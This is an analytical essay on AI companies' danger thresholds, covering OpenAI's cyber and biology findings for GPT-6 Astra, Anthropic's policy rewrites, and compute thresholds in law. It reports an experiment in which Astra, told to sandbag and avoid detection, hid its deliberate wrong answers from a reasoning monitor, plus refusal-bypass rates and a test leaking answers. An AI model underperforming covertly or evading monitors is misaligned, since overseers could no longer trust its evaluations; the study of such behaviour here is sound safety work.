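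Those safeguards included restricted access. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cybersecurity features at first, and that OpenAI accepted this would delay some legitimate defensive work. The company also trained Astra to refuse harmful requests. On a set of prompts designed to get around its refusals, Astra refused 91.5 percent, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Because some prompts still got through, OpenAI also relied on other layers of protection.

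### What a perfect score left undecided

OpenAI based the September finding on benchmarks and on trials supervised by experts. Astra's most striking result was 100 percent on ExploitBench, the test that uses known software flaws. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the release, the test contains 41 flaws and the model gets five attempts at each. It receives full credit for a flaw if any one attempt succeeds completely.

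A model can get a perfect score under this rule even if some of its attempts fail. Suppose each attempt has an independent 70 percent chance of success, whichever flaw the model is trying to exploit. Its chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts is 1 − 0.3⁵, or 99.8 percent, and its chance of doing so on all 41 flaws is about 90 percent. Counting the best of several attempts is reasonable when testing a dangerous ability, because an attacker can also try again. But "100 percent" on this test means that Astra could exploit every flaw at least once, which is a weaker claim than most readers would assume.

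OpenAI's worry about contamination had some basis. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different, publicly known flaw in the same software and succeeded with that one. The workaround was clever, but it doesn't show that the model could exploit a flaw that wasn't in its training data.

In the newer internal version of the test, every flaw had become public after the model's training data ended. Astra succeeded far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used much less computation. It also found and used two previously unknown flaws, which is stronger evidence than the perfect score because the model could not have memorized them.

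The expert trials came closest to the wording of the threshold. OpenAI's security specialists gave Astra source code, some standard tools and the goal of breaking into widely used, well-protected software. They watched for safety and checked the results but were not allowed to offer ideas. Astra broke into a browser after 29 hours. The specialists then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the official release, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to that version, which took another 12 hours. In a separate trial, Astra took control of an operating system within 12 hours.

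OpenAI also hired the security company Irregular to run its own tests. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest category.

The framework offers two ways to reach the Critical threshold, and OpenAI's explanation followed the first. This requires a model to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity, with no human help, in "many hardened real-world critical systems". The evidence fits some of these words better than others:

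| Wording | Evidence that Astra met it | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown flaws | Astra found and exploited them in several kinds of test. | Very little. |
| "all severity levels" | The attacks included some of the most serious kind. | OpenAI gave no breakdown by severity. |
| "many" | OpenAI's experts described a browser and an operating system. Irregular's tests added phones and cloud databases. | Nobody had fixed a number. |
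| "hardened" | Astra succeeded against the official browser release and a hardened operating system. | Irregular saw no success on fully hardened targets. |
| "critical systems" | Huge numbers of people depend on this kind of software. | The word could also be reserved for things like power grids and banks. |
| "without human intervention" | The experts supplied no ideas during the trials. | They did tell Astra to try again on the official browser release. |

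A company that wanted to avoid the Critical label could have used the right-hand column to argue against it, saying that two systems are not "many" and citing Irregular's result on fully hardened targets. OpenAI interpreted the ambiguous wording more cautiously, which seems right for a model that could break into a well-protected browser in less than two days. But the wording did not require this interpretation, so another company, or OpenAI itself under more commercial pressure, could reach the opposite finding from the same results.

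### How Astra's biology results were counted

OpenAI also had to decide whether Astra could help a novice make a known biological weapon, which would put it at the High threshold. It used four automated tests, each with its own indicative threshold, or cutoff. For three of the tests, OpenAI set the cutoff at or near the 80th percentile of scores from a group of experts. The groups had only 36, 19 and 12 people. For the fourth, the cutoff was the score experts would get if each question were answered with their most common choice.

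The outcome of one test depends on how refusals are counted. Astra's safety training sometimes led it to decline questions it might have been able to answer correctly. OpenAI therefore also calculated an upper bound by counting every refusal as correct.

| Test | Cutoff | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting in virology | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
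| Errors in published lab procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished lab procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra exceeded two cutoffs on its unadjusted scores and three on its adjusted scores. OpenAI used the adjusted scores and treated the model as High as a precaution, but acknowledged that laboratory studies might later change this conclusion. It also suspected that two of the tests had become too easy to be informative and was considering retiring them.

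The Critical threshold for biology concerns experts who want to create something new and highly dangerous. OpenAI used four tests of biological prediction and design, three of them new, and Astra fell short of every cutoff. The company based the cutoffs for the new tests on internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and conceded that setting them was difficult. On a test of predicting how changes to a protein affect its function, for example, Astra scored 0.40 against a cutoff of 0.60.

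OpenAI retired two older tests at the same time. In one, the name of a setting in the test environment had revealed to some versions of the model how many of the answers were right. OpenAI also published Astra's results on the retired tests, which eases the suspicion that changing tests while assessing a model would normally raise. Astra scored 0 percent on one, where the cutoff was 30, and 11 percent on the other, where the cutoff was 90, so the old tests would have led to the same finding.

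A low score shows that a model is below a danger threshold only if the model didn't underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI tested whether Astra could sandbag by instructing it to do badly on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 percent. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught less than 11 percent of the questions it had deliberately missed, compared with nearly all for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't catch covert sandbagging reliably.

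Astra did this because researchers told it to, so the experiment is not evidence that it deliberately underperformed in the biology tests. But the experiment does make "not crossed" a weaker finding than it used to be. A company could largely trust a low score from a less capable model, but with a model like Astra it also needs some reason to believe that the model did not deliberately underperform.

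### Claude Opus 4 and precautionary safeguards

Anthropic had faced similar uncertainty more than a year earlier. Its policy at the time grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3 was meant mainly to keep people with modest resources and expertise from getting help with chemical or biological weapons, and to make the model harder to steal. All of Anthropic's earlier models had operated under the less demanding ASL-2.

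In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards without determining that the model had crossed the threshold that required them. The company had shown that earlier models were clearly below the threshold, but it could not do so for Opus 4, partly because of the results of its uplift trial. It therefore applied the safeguards first and continued to study whether the model had crossed the threshold. The safeguards included classifiers, separate AI systems that screen requests and answers for dangerous content.

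Precautionary activation let a company release a model with protections and settle later whether it had crossed the threshold. A company that had to prove danger before adding protections could spend months arguing about a borderline result while the model was on sale. Anthropic (2026) reported in its review of the policy that ASL-3 had been feasible, at a reasonable cost to the company.

The approach becomes harder to sustain at higher levels, where the safeguards are much more expensive. Anthropic warned that some of the protections it had once planned for later levels might be impossible for one company to provide. For example, it cited a report by RAND, a research organization, which found that securing models against theft by the most capable governments was not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. A company that can't apply the safeguards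 whenever it is unsure has a much stronger reason to want a definite answer about whether a model has crossed the threshold.

### The zone of ambiguity

When Anthropic wrote its first policy in 2023, it expected to get definite answers about whether a model had crossed a threshold. It hoped to show that evidence to governments and other companies and persuade them to act. By February 2026 it had concluded that this had mostly not happened. Its models had clearly approached some thresholds, but it often could not tell whether they had passed them, a situation it called the "zone of ambiguity".

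Anthropic's main example was biology. Its models now passed most of the tests that staff could run quickly and easily, so the company could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low, but passing them was not enough to show convincingly that it was high. Anthropic had supported an extensive trial in a real laboratory to get better evidence, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

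The delay matters more when a trial finds no clear benefit, because a more capable successor may have crossed the threshold by the time the trial ends. A finding that a model substantially helps novices would still apply, since the successor would presumably help them at least as much. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months for software tasks, a model released at the end of a six-month trial would have a time horizon about three times as long as the tested model's. Biological capabilities may not advance at the same speed as programming, but a reassuring result would still be out of date.

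Quick tests can therefore clear a weak model but cannot show that a strong one is dangerous. Slow studies can show danger, but they cannot clear the latest model because their results cover its predecessors. A model falls into the zone of ambiguity when it passes the quick tests and the slow studies of its predecessors have found nothing definite. More money would help somewhat, for example by paying for larger trials that start earlier, but it would not make cells grow faster or shorten the time a novice needs to learn laboratory work.

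When a company applies safeguards as a precaution, they cover only its own model. Anthropic admitted that its internal uncertainty made for a weak public case that the rest of the industry should act. A legislator who hears that a company applied strict safeguards because it wasn't sure whether they were necessary may conclude that voluntary precautions are working, or that there was never much to worry about.

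### A survey in place of a test

Anthropic ran into the same difficulty with its threshold for AI research. In early 2026 that threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at the company. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had reached the top of most of the automated tests that might have ruled this out. According to the model's system card, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of its own staff instead. None of the 16 participants believed the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better supporting software.

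There is a good argument for asking these people, because they knew the Anthropic job that the threshold describes. Unlike an Angoff panel, they had worked with the model they were judging and could watch it at work. They would also notice weaknesses that short tests miss, such as losing track of a project's purpose over several days.

The survey was still weak evidence for an important finding. If 15 percent of the company's researchers had thought the model could do the job, a random sample of 16 would have contained none of them about 7 percent of the time. The participants were also employees with a financial interest in the company, and a "yes" could have led to costly new requirements. Even honest participants might have disagreed about what an entry-level researcher does. The job also changes, because junior staff who use AI for routine work spend more time on what AI does badly. Someone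 who compares the model with today's junior colleague may be applying a higher standard than the threshold was meant to set.

Anthropic could easily improve some of this by surveying more people, letting them answer anonymously and defining the job by a list of tasks. It could also ask the same question about each new model and treat a rise from no "yes" answers to three or four as a warning. The conflict of interest is harder to remove as long as only employees have enough experience with an unreleased model to answer.

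### The biology finding on Claude Mythos 5.2

By the fall of 2026, Anthropic was treating its models as having reached its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons. It still had to decide whether they had reached the higher threshold for new ones, and in November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter about AI, agreed with that judgment in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but he doubted that tests like these would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened. His worry applies to every threshold that depends on early warning. Google DeepMind's alert for Gemini 2.5 Pro was useful because the model's abilities fell between the alert threshold and the critical level, which left the company time to prepare. If the next model passes both at once, the alert will come too late to give the company that time.

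## How companies rewrite their thresholds

The companies that decide whether a model has crossed a danger threshold can also change the threshold. Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026. OpenAI has published two versions of its framework and announced a third, and Google DeepMind has revised its own several times.

The companies present these revisions as learning. In 2023 they were writing rules for models that nobody had built yet, so it would be strange if they had got everything right. Critics see companies moving a threshold when it is about to cost them something. Four questions help to tell the two apart:

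1. Was a model close to the threshold, or a costly obligation about to take effect?
2. Did the change make the rules stricter or looser?
3. Did the company publish a reason, and did it depend on something the company had not known before?
4. Did anyone outside the company have to approve the change?

Revising a threshold just as a model nears it is only weak evidence that the revision is self-serving, because that is also when a company studies the threshold most closely. Suppose that 60 percent of honest revisions and 90 percent of self-serving ones happen at that point. Someone who first thought the two kinds equally likely should then raise the chance that such a revision is self-serving from 50 percent to only 60 percent, or 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6).

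### Anthropic's changes in 2024 and 2025

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called for a full round of tests every three months, and version 2.0, from October 2024, allowed six. Version 2.0 also downgraded the threshold for models that can copy themselves and keep running without human help. Reaching it had automatically required stronger safeguards, but now led only to more testing and faster preparation. Anthropic said it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the danger, and no longer thought these abilities called for ASL-3 safeguards at the level it had first considered. Version 2.0 also added a threshold for models that could significantly advance AI development. At the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the newest model for which Anthropic had published an assessment.

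Anthropic also admitted that it had not fully followed version 1.0. It had finished its latest tests three days late, and some of them left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability. In one area, the tests were not designed to establish the required sixfold buffer. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing these failures. Version 2.0 then doubled the interval between tests and relaxed the buffer. Anthropic's argument that a longer interval would prevent rushed, lower-quality tests is plausible, but a three-day delay doesn't show that the interval needed to double.

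Anthropic made its next changes as it prepared to release Claude Opus 4, the first model to need ASL-3 safeguards. The company had originally promised to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. It dropped that promise in version 2.1, published on March 31, 2025, explaining that dangerous capabilities do not fall neatly into levels. Version 2.1 also tightened the policy by adding a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programs.

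Version 2.2 followed on May 14, and Anthropic released Opus 4 later that month. The new version changed a footnote about which attackers the ASL-3 security standard required Anthropic to stop from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as a skilled employee working for a foreign government. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, so Anthropic no longer had to show that it could stop a skilled employee from stealing the weights.

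Anthropic argued that the danger from biological weapons came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen if somebody found a general way around the model's refusals than if one of a few employees stole the model. The argument is somewhat persuasive, but a thief could also give many people an unguarded model by posting the weights online. Anthropic could have made the argument in 2023, since it didn't depend on new evidence, but made it in the month when the standard first applied to a model.

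### Version 3.0

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. The table compares the main points of the old and new versions, mostly as described in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's assessment for GovAI, an AI governance research organization.

| | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| **Pausing** | A commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable | No such commitment |
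| **Security against theft by governments** | Required at higher capability levels | Recommended for the whole industry |
| **AI research, lower threshold** | A model could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic" | Removed |
| **AI research, upper threshold** | A model could cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling" | A model could "compress two years of 2018-2024 AI progress into a single year" |
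| **Nuclear and radiological weapons** | Included | Removed |
| **Sabotage by the model** | No separate category | New threshold |
| **Reports on overall risk** | Not regular | Every three to six months |

Anthropic formally merged its two AI research thresholds into one. But it had already been using two years of progress in a single year as its working definition of the upper threshold, so the merger mainly removed the lower threshold.

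Claude Opus 4.6 was very close to that lower threshold. On February 10, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that the model did not cross it but that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". The company relied mostly on a staff survey.

Removing the threshold spared Anthropic less work than one might think, though the timing looks bad. Crossing it would have required an "affirmative case" explaining how the company had identified and reduced the risks from a model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic had already promised to write similar reports for all its most capable models, and it published the one for Opus 4.6 on the day it announced its finding. Removing the threshold mainly meant that Anthropic didn't have to keep defending an uncertain judgment that the model hadn't crossed it, or declare that it had without believing so.

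Anthropic's removal of nuclear and radiological weapons does worse on the third question because, as Williams and Freund note, the new policy did not explain it. They suggest that Anthropic may no longer have considered these risks likely to lead to catastrophe, but readers shouldn't have to guess why a company stopped covering a type of weapon.

### The dropped commitment to pause

A rule in version 2.2 implied the commitment to pause. Anthropic could deploy a model only if the model was far enough from the thresholds or the required safeguards were in place. If the company could not build the safeguards in time, it would have to stop.

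Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023. He recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that one goal was to make companies work urgently on safeguards. A company has a strong reason to finish certain protections if its own policy says that training a more capable model without them is unsafe.

Anthropic's main argument for the change was that total risk depends on what every developer does. It said that if one company paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace of development, and the company that paused would no longer be able to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

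In 2023, Anthropic expected that it could not provide some of the later safeguards alone, and it hoped that governments would be helping by the time models needed them. By 2026, it had concluded that government action was slow and that the political climate favored competitiveness over safety. It could have kept the old structure and defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

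So Anthropic had learned mostly about politics and cost. A company has reason to move a threshold if evidence shows that a capability is less dangerous than expected. Learning that safeguards cost too much for one company is a reason to change what it promises, but doesn't make the model any safer. Version 3.0 partly reflects this distinction by keeping the stricter standards as recommendations for the industry, so readers can still compare what Anthropic does with what it thinks every company should do.

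Williams and Freund's first reaction to version 3.0 was negative, and they still thought that dropping the commitment to pause made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They thought that breaking the commitment would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps regulators. A real pause would have shown that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and might have pushed others to act. If Anthropic instead published a report acknowledging that the risk was unacceptable but defending the release, the effect would be much smaller. They also worried that other companies, many of which had copied Anthropic's policy, would weaken their own without adding anything in return.

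They came to a more favorable view by comparing Anthropic's options. It could keep the promise and pause, and so fall behind. It could keep the promise and use an exception for reckless competitors, which would tempt it to argue that its own model added little risk even when it added a lot. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They preferred the third option, partly because they had never thought a pause was likely. They also valued the roadmap of safety goals and the new risk reports, which cover models Anthropic uses only internally. They noted that Anthropic had not weakened any safeguard already in use.

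In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz was harsher, saying Anthropic had broken promises that many people had based important decisions on. Williams and Freund agreed that Anthropic had let people believe the commitment was firmer than it was.

Their comparison is persuasive but leaves out a fourth option. Anthropic could have replaced the promise to pause with smaller promises it could keep on its own. Williams and Freund themselves suggest some, such as a minimum level of spending on the roadmap's goals or a requirement that the board approve the release of models above a certain capability. They also think a company that blames a collective problem should push harder for regulation.

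Anthropic has since changed some of the measures it offered in place of the pause. In version 3.0, it promised to share unredacted risk reports with all staff who held regular clearance. Less than five months later, in July 2026, version 3.4 reduced this to at least 200 employees because some of the information was highly sensitive and the company was growing. But other changes strengthened outside scrutiny. In April, Anthropic let its Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of the reports and approve the reviewers, and version 3.4 required the company to disclose when it redacts something.

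### Three definitions of faster AI research

Anthropic clarified the remaining AI research threshold in version 3.1, five weeks after version 3.0. Readers had pointed out that compressing two years of progress into one could mean either that AI capabilities improve twice as fast or that researchers become twice as productive. Anthropic chose the first meaning and said this did not significantly change the policy's substance.

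The two meanings can differ widely. Suppose that the rate of progress rises with the square root of researchers' productivity, because experiments also depend on a fixed supply of computing power. Doubling productivity would then speed up progress by a factor of √2, or about 1.4, and doubling the rate of progress would take a fourfold gain in productivity. Under the clarified wording, a company that had expected the threshold to apply at a twofold gain in productivity would not reach it until productivity had quadrupled.

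The July revision, version 3.4, narrowed the threshold again by excluding cases in which AI only offsets a slowdown and the pace of progress stays constant. Anthropic reasoned that the threshold was meant to catch the start of runaway improvement, in which AI speeds up the building of better AI. A constant pace gives less reason to expect this. Unlike the argument about competitors, this one addresses the danger.

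Anthropic's models were probably close to the threshold at the time. Its August 2026 risk report covered the models it had on July 15, a week after the revision, including Claude Mythos 5. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from these models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the early warning threshold.

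Outsiders can check only part of this. METR saw private data for a separate study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted information could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk, and it noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

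Anthropic then declared the threshold met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and had warned in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 9, Anthropic judged in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model had not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, the company announced in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models". The two statements are compatible because version 3.4 lets the company count a doubling it expects as well as one it has observed.

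Anthropic declared the threshold crossed four months after rewriting it, so avoiding that outcome was probably not the only reason for the rewrite. But crossing it no longer had the same consequences. The old policy required a company to have safeguards before it went ahead. Version 3.4 mainly commits Anthropic to work on safeguards, such as ambitious security projects and complete records of its AI development, and to publish the results. Any promise to delay depends on what competitors are doing.

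On November 30, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Dario Amodei, the chief executive, wrote that safety and security measures had to keep up with the pace of development. Anthropic thus held back models nine months after it stopped promising to do so, which weakens the fear that it would never stop once it had dropped the commitment. But the pause applied only to releases. Amodei still opposed pausing development, which he called "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Without a published rule for when a pause should begin, outsiders also cannot tell whether this one is ending too early.

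### OpenAI's 2025 revision

OpenAI (2023) called the first version of its Preparedness Framework a "living document". Under that version, OpenAI rated models as Low, Medium, High or Critical in several categories of risk, including persuasion. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and kept only the High and Critical levels.

OpenAI's old Critical level for persuasion described a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, saying it did not fit the definition of severe harm. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, was not convinced by that reason. He accepted that society as a whole has to deal with many of the dangers of persuasion but did not think this excused OpenAI. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a more technical critique, supported the removal but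 raised some concern about models that manipulate and deceive people.

OpenAI released o3 in the same month, but cost alone doesn't easily explain this change. OpenAI had rated an earlier model, o3-mini, only Medium for persuasion, a rating that allowed a model to be sold. OpenAI's reason is circular, because the company wrote the definition that persuasion failed to meet. The law has since required OpenAI to return to a related subject, and the company's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, lists harmful manipulation as a risk area.

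Dropping Low and Medium made the framework simpler, since neither level had stopped a release, but it also removed an early signal. Outsiders could previously see a model move from Low to Medium and expect more serious risks within a generation or two. Now they might hear nothing until a model reaches High.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the phrase could still justify almost any level of protection, because the new text never specifies how sure the company must be that its safeguards work. The critique also credits the new framework with covering the risk that a model might act against OpenAI's wishes while staff use it internally. The old framework dealt with misbehaving models in a single sentence.

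The first version had also promised that independent outsiders would audit OpenAI's test results. The second provides for outside evaluation only when OpenAI decides that a release warrants it. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI had ignored the original promise, which makes the new one "weaker but more honest". Williams and Freund defend Anthropic's rewrite in much the same way. But a company can always make its rules more honest by lowering them to match its behavior, when it could instead change its behavior to meet the rules.

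### The rewrite that OpenAI announced in 2026

OpenAI announced its next revision on August 18, 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face and the first warning about Astra's abilities. This time it mostly tightened its practices. Before the incident, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal use of its best models and on their largest training runs, so some work in which models used tools went unmonitored. Afterwards it expanded the monitoring and isolated risky experiments more thoroughly from the internet. OpenAI acknowledged that the security work had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. It also began to require stronger evidence throughout training that a model behaves as intended.

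By early December, OpenAI had described new practices but had not published a new version of the framework. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any major reinforcement learning run. It offered initial guidelines and said the company was still working on a framework "to codify these practices". On November 18, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* explained how the company contains models during research, tests and monitors them in internal use, and protects them against misuse after release.

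OpenAI therefore judged Astra in September by the 2025 wording, which it had already announced it would replace. This is reassuring in one way, because the company did not move the Critical threshold before deciding whether Astra had crossed it. But the new framework could still raise the Critical threshold for cyberattacks so that models like Astra fall below it. OpenAI would then need to point to evidence that such models were less dangerous than it had thought. Better safeguards would not justify the change, because the threshold is based on what a model could do without them.

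### Google DeepMind's additions

Google DeepMind published its first framework in May 2024 and revised it twice in 2025. Its recent changes have mostly been additions. It introduced a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own framework. Google DeepMind added the lower Tracked Capability Levels in April 2026, and *Google raises security to level 2+* (Rijo, 2026) describes a further revision in September 2026. Google now has lower tiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for models that act against their developers' wishes, and it has raised its security level for three types of dangerous capability.

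A new lower tier gives an early signal, like the one OpenAI lost when it dropped its Medium level. Tiers are easy to add if they require only a closer look. The higher security level is better evidence of strictness, because the company has to pay for it. These revisions came after Gemini 2.5 Pro had set off Google's alert for cyberattacks, so companies do not always loosen their rules when a model approaches a threshold.

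### Clauses about competitors

Anthropic's first policy contained a very narrow exception for reckless competitors. Williams and Freund recount that it applied only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help stop it. Version 2.0 broadened the exception, letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic promised to press the US government to act in that case.

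Version 3.0 reversed the starting point. Anthropic had previously started from a high standard, which it could lower if competitors did not match it. For its most capable models it now starts from a lower standard, which it will raise if competitors have strong safeguards or if it has a clear lead. The difference shows up when nobody knows what competitors are doing:

| What Anthropic knows | Version 2.0 to 2.2 | Version 3.0 onward |
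|---|---|---|
| All relevant competitors have strong safeguards | Higher standard | Higher standard |
| Competitors are far behind | Higher standard | Higher standard |
| A dangerous competitor has weak safeguards | May lower its standard | Lower standard |
| The evidence is unclear | Higher standard | Lower standard |

The last row probably matters most, since AI companies keep much of their security and internal testing secret. Anthropic expects that it often won't have enough information to tell which situation it is in. It says it would still strongly consider a pause in other cases, but that leaves the decision to Anthropic's judgment.

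In April 2025, OpenAI added its own clause, which lets it relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The company's announcement, quoted in *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025), listed four conditions. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly admit the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective" than the competitor's.

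The last condition would keep two companies that both followed it from repeatedly weakening their safeguards in response to each other, since they can't each be more protective than the other. It does much less against a competitor with no such rule. If that company has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could remove most of its own and still be more protective. Only the third condition would then limit OpenAI, and OpenAI decides whether it has met that condition. The requirement to announce the change publicly is more useful. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* suggests that the clause could even make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards are inadequate, because the framework now provides for such an admission.

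### Learning or retreat

Here is how the main changes look on the first three questions.

| Change | Timing | Direction | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic doubles its testing interval, October 2024 | After tests finished three days late | Looser | Rushed tests are worse |
| OpenAI drops persuasion, April 2025 | No model rated High | Looser | It does not fit the definition of severe harm |
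| Anthropic excludes more insiders, May 2025 | Same month as Claude Opus 4 | Looser | Theft by employees adds little to the risk |
| Anthropic removes the lower AI research threshold, February 2026 | Two weeks after it struggled to rule out Claude Opus 4.6 | Looser | Fixed capability levels proved ambiguous |
| Anthropic drops the commitment to pause, February 2026 | Before its models needed the next level of safeguards | Looser | One company's pause may not reduce total risk |
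| Anthropic narrows the AI research threshold, July 2026 | Models probably close | Looser | A constant pace does not suggest runaway improvement |
| OpenAI tightens its practices, August 2026 | After a break-in and the warning about Astra | Stricter | Internal testing had become more dangerous |
| Google DeepMind adds tiers and security, 2026 | After an alert in 2025 | Stricter | More capable models need earlier warning |

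The May 2025 change to the insider rule looks most like a retreat, though a small one. Anthropic loosened a specific requirement just before that requirement took effect, for a reason it could have given much earlier. The July 2026 revision looks more like learning, despite its timing, because the reason concerned the danger itself and Anthropic soon declared the threshold met anyway. Dropping the commitment to pause was both learning and retreat, because Anthropic had learned that governments were not going to share the burden and responded by reducing its own.

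Taken together, Anthropic's changes mostly loosened the rules about when it had to stop or what it had to build first, and mostly strengthened the rules about what it had to report and who could review it. Reporting is less of a burden than stopping, so this pattern fits the view that the company revises its rules to make them easier to meet. The pattern would also make sense if the company had become less sure where the danger begins and wanted more people to look at the evidence.

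The companies approved all the changes themselves, so the fourth question does not distinguish between these cases. Anthropic's board must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but the trust cannot veto a new version of the policy. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so the public may have no chance to object beforehand.

In its roadmap, Anthropic promises to try not to make a goal less ambitious simply because it has failed to reach it. The company could apply the same rule to its capability thresholds. Whenever it loosened a threshold, it would have to state which model was closest to it, what the old wording would have required for that model, and what evidence about the danger had changed.

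## How lawmakers chose and revise compute thresholds

AI companies can change their own capability thresholds with a board vote, but not the thresholds that legislators have written. Most legislated thresholds are based on the computation used to train a model rather than on what the model can do. A developer can calculate this number before training begins, and a regulator can check it without running any tests. But training compute can be a misleading guide to a model's abilities, as two models from 2024 show.

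### Estimating training compute

A simple formula gives a good estimate for most language models:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers that make up a model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from, usually short words or parts of longer ones. For each token, the computer performs about 2 operations per parameter to make a prediction, one multiplication and one addition. It then performs about 4 more per parameter to work out how to adjust the parameters, for a total of about 6.

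Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for any one token. The formula should count only these active parameters. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

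Counting all 671 billion parameters would give about 6 × 10^25, which is 18 times too high and would wrongly put the model above the EU's main threshold.

The table shows which legal thresholds each model passes and how the two scored in DeepSeek's own tests.

| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| EU, general-purpose model (10^23) | yes | yes |
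| EU, presumed systemic risk (10^25) | yes | no |
| California, New York and South Korea (10^26) | no | no |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 88.6% | 88.5% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 51.1% | 59.1% |
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 73.8% | 90.2% |

Llama took more than 11 times as much computation to train as DeepSeek-V3, and EU law presumes that it poses a systemic risk. The law makes no such presumption about DeepSeek-V3, although that model matched Llama on general knowledge and did much better at science and mathematics. These results deserve some suspicion because DeepSeek tested its own model, but bias alone is hard to accept as the explanation for a 16-point gap in mathematics.

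Researchers who don't know the number of parameters or tokens can estimate training compute from the hardware. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform up to 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. Multiplying the weekly figure by the number of chips and weeks gives an upper limit. Chips run below their maximum speed in real training, so researchers also have to estimate how far below.

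### The 10^26 threshold in the 2023 executive order

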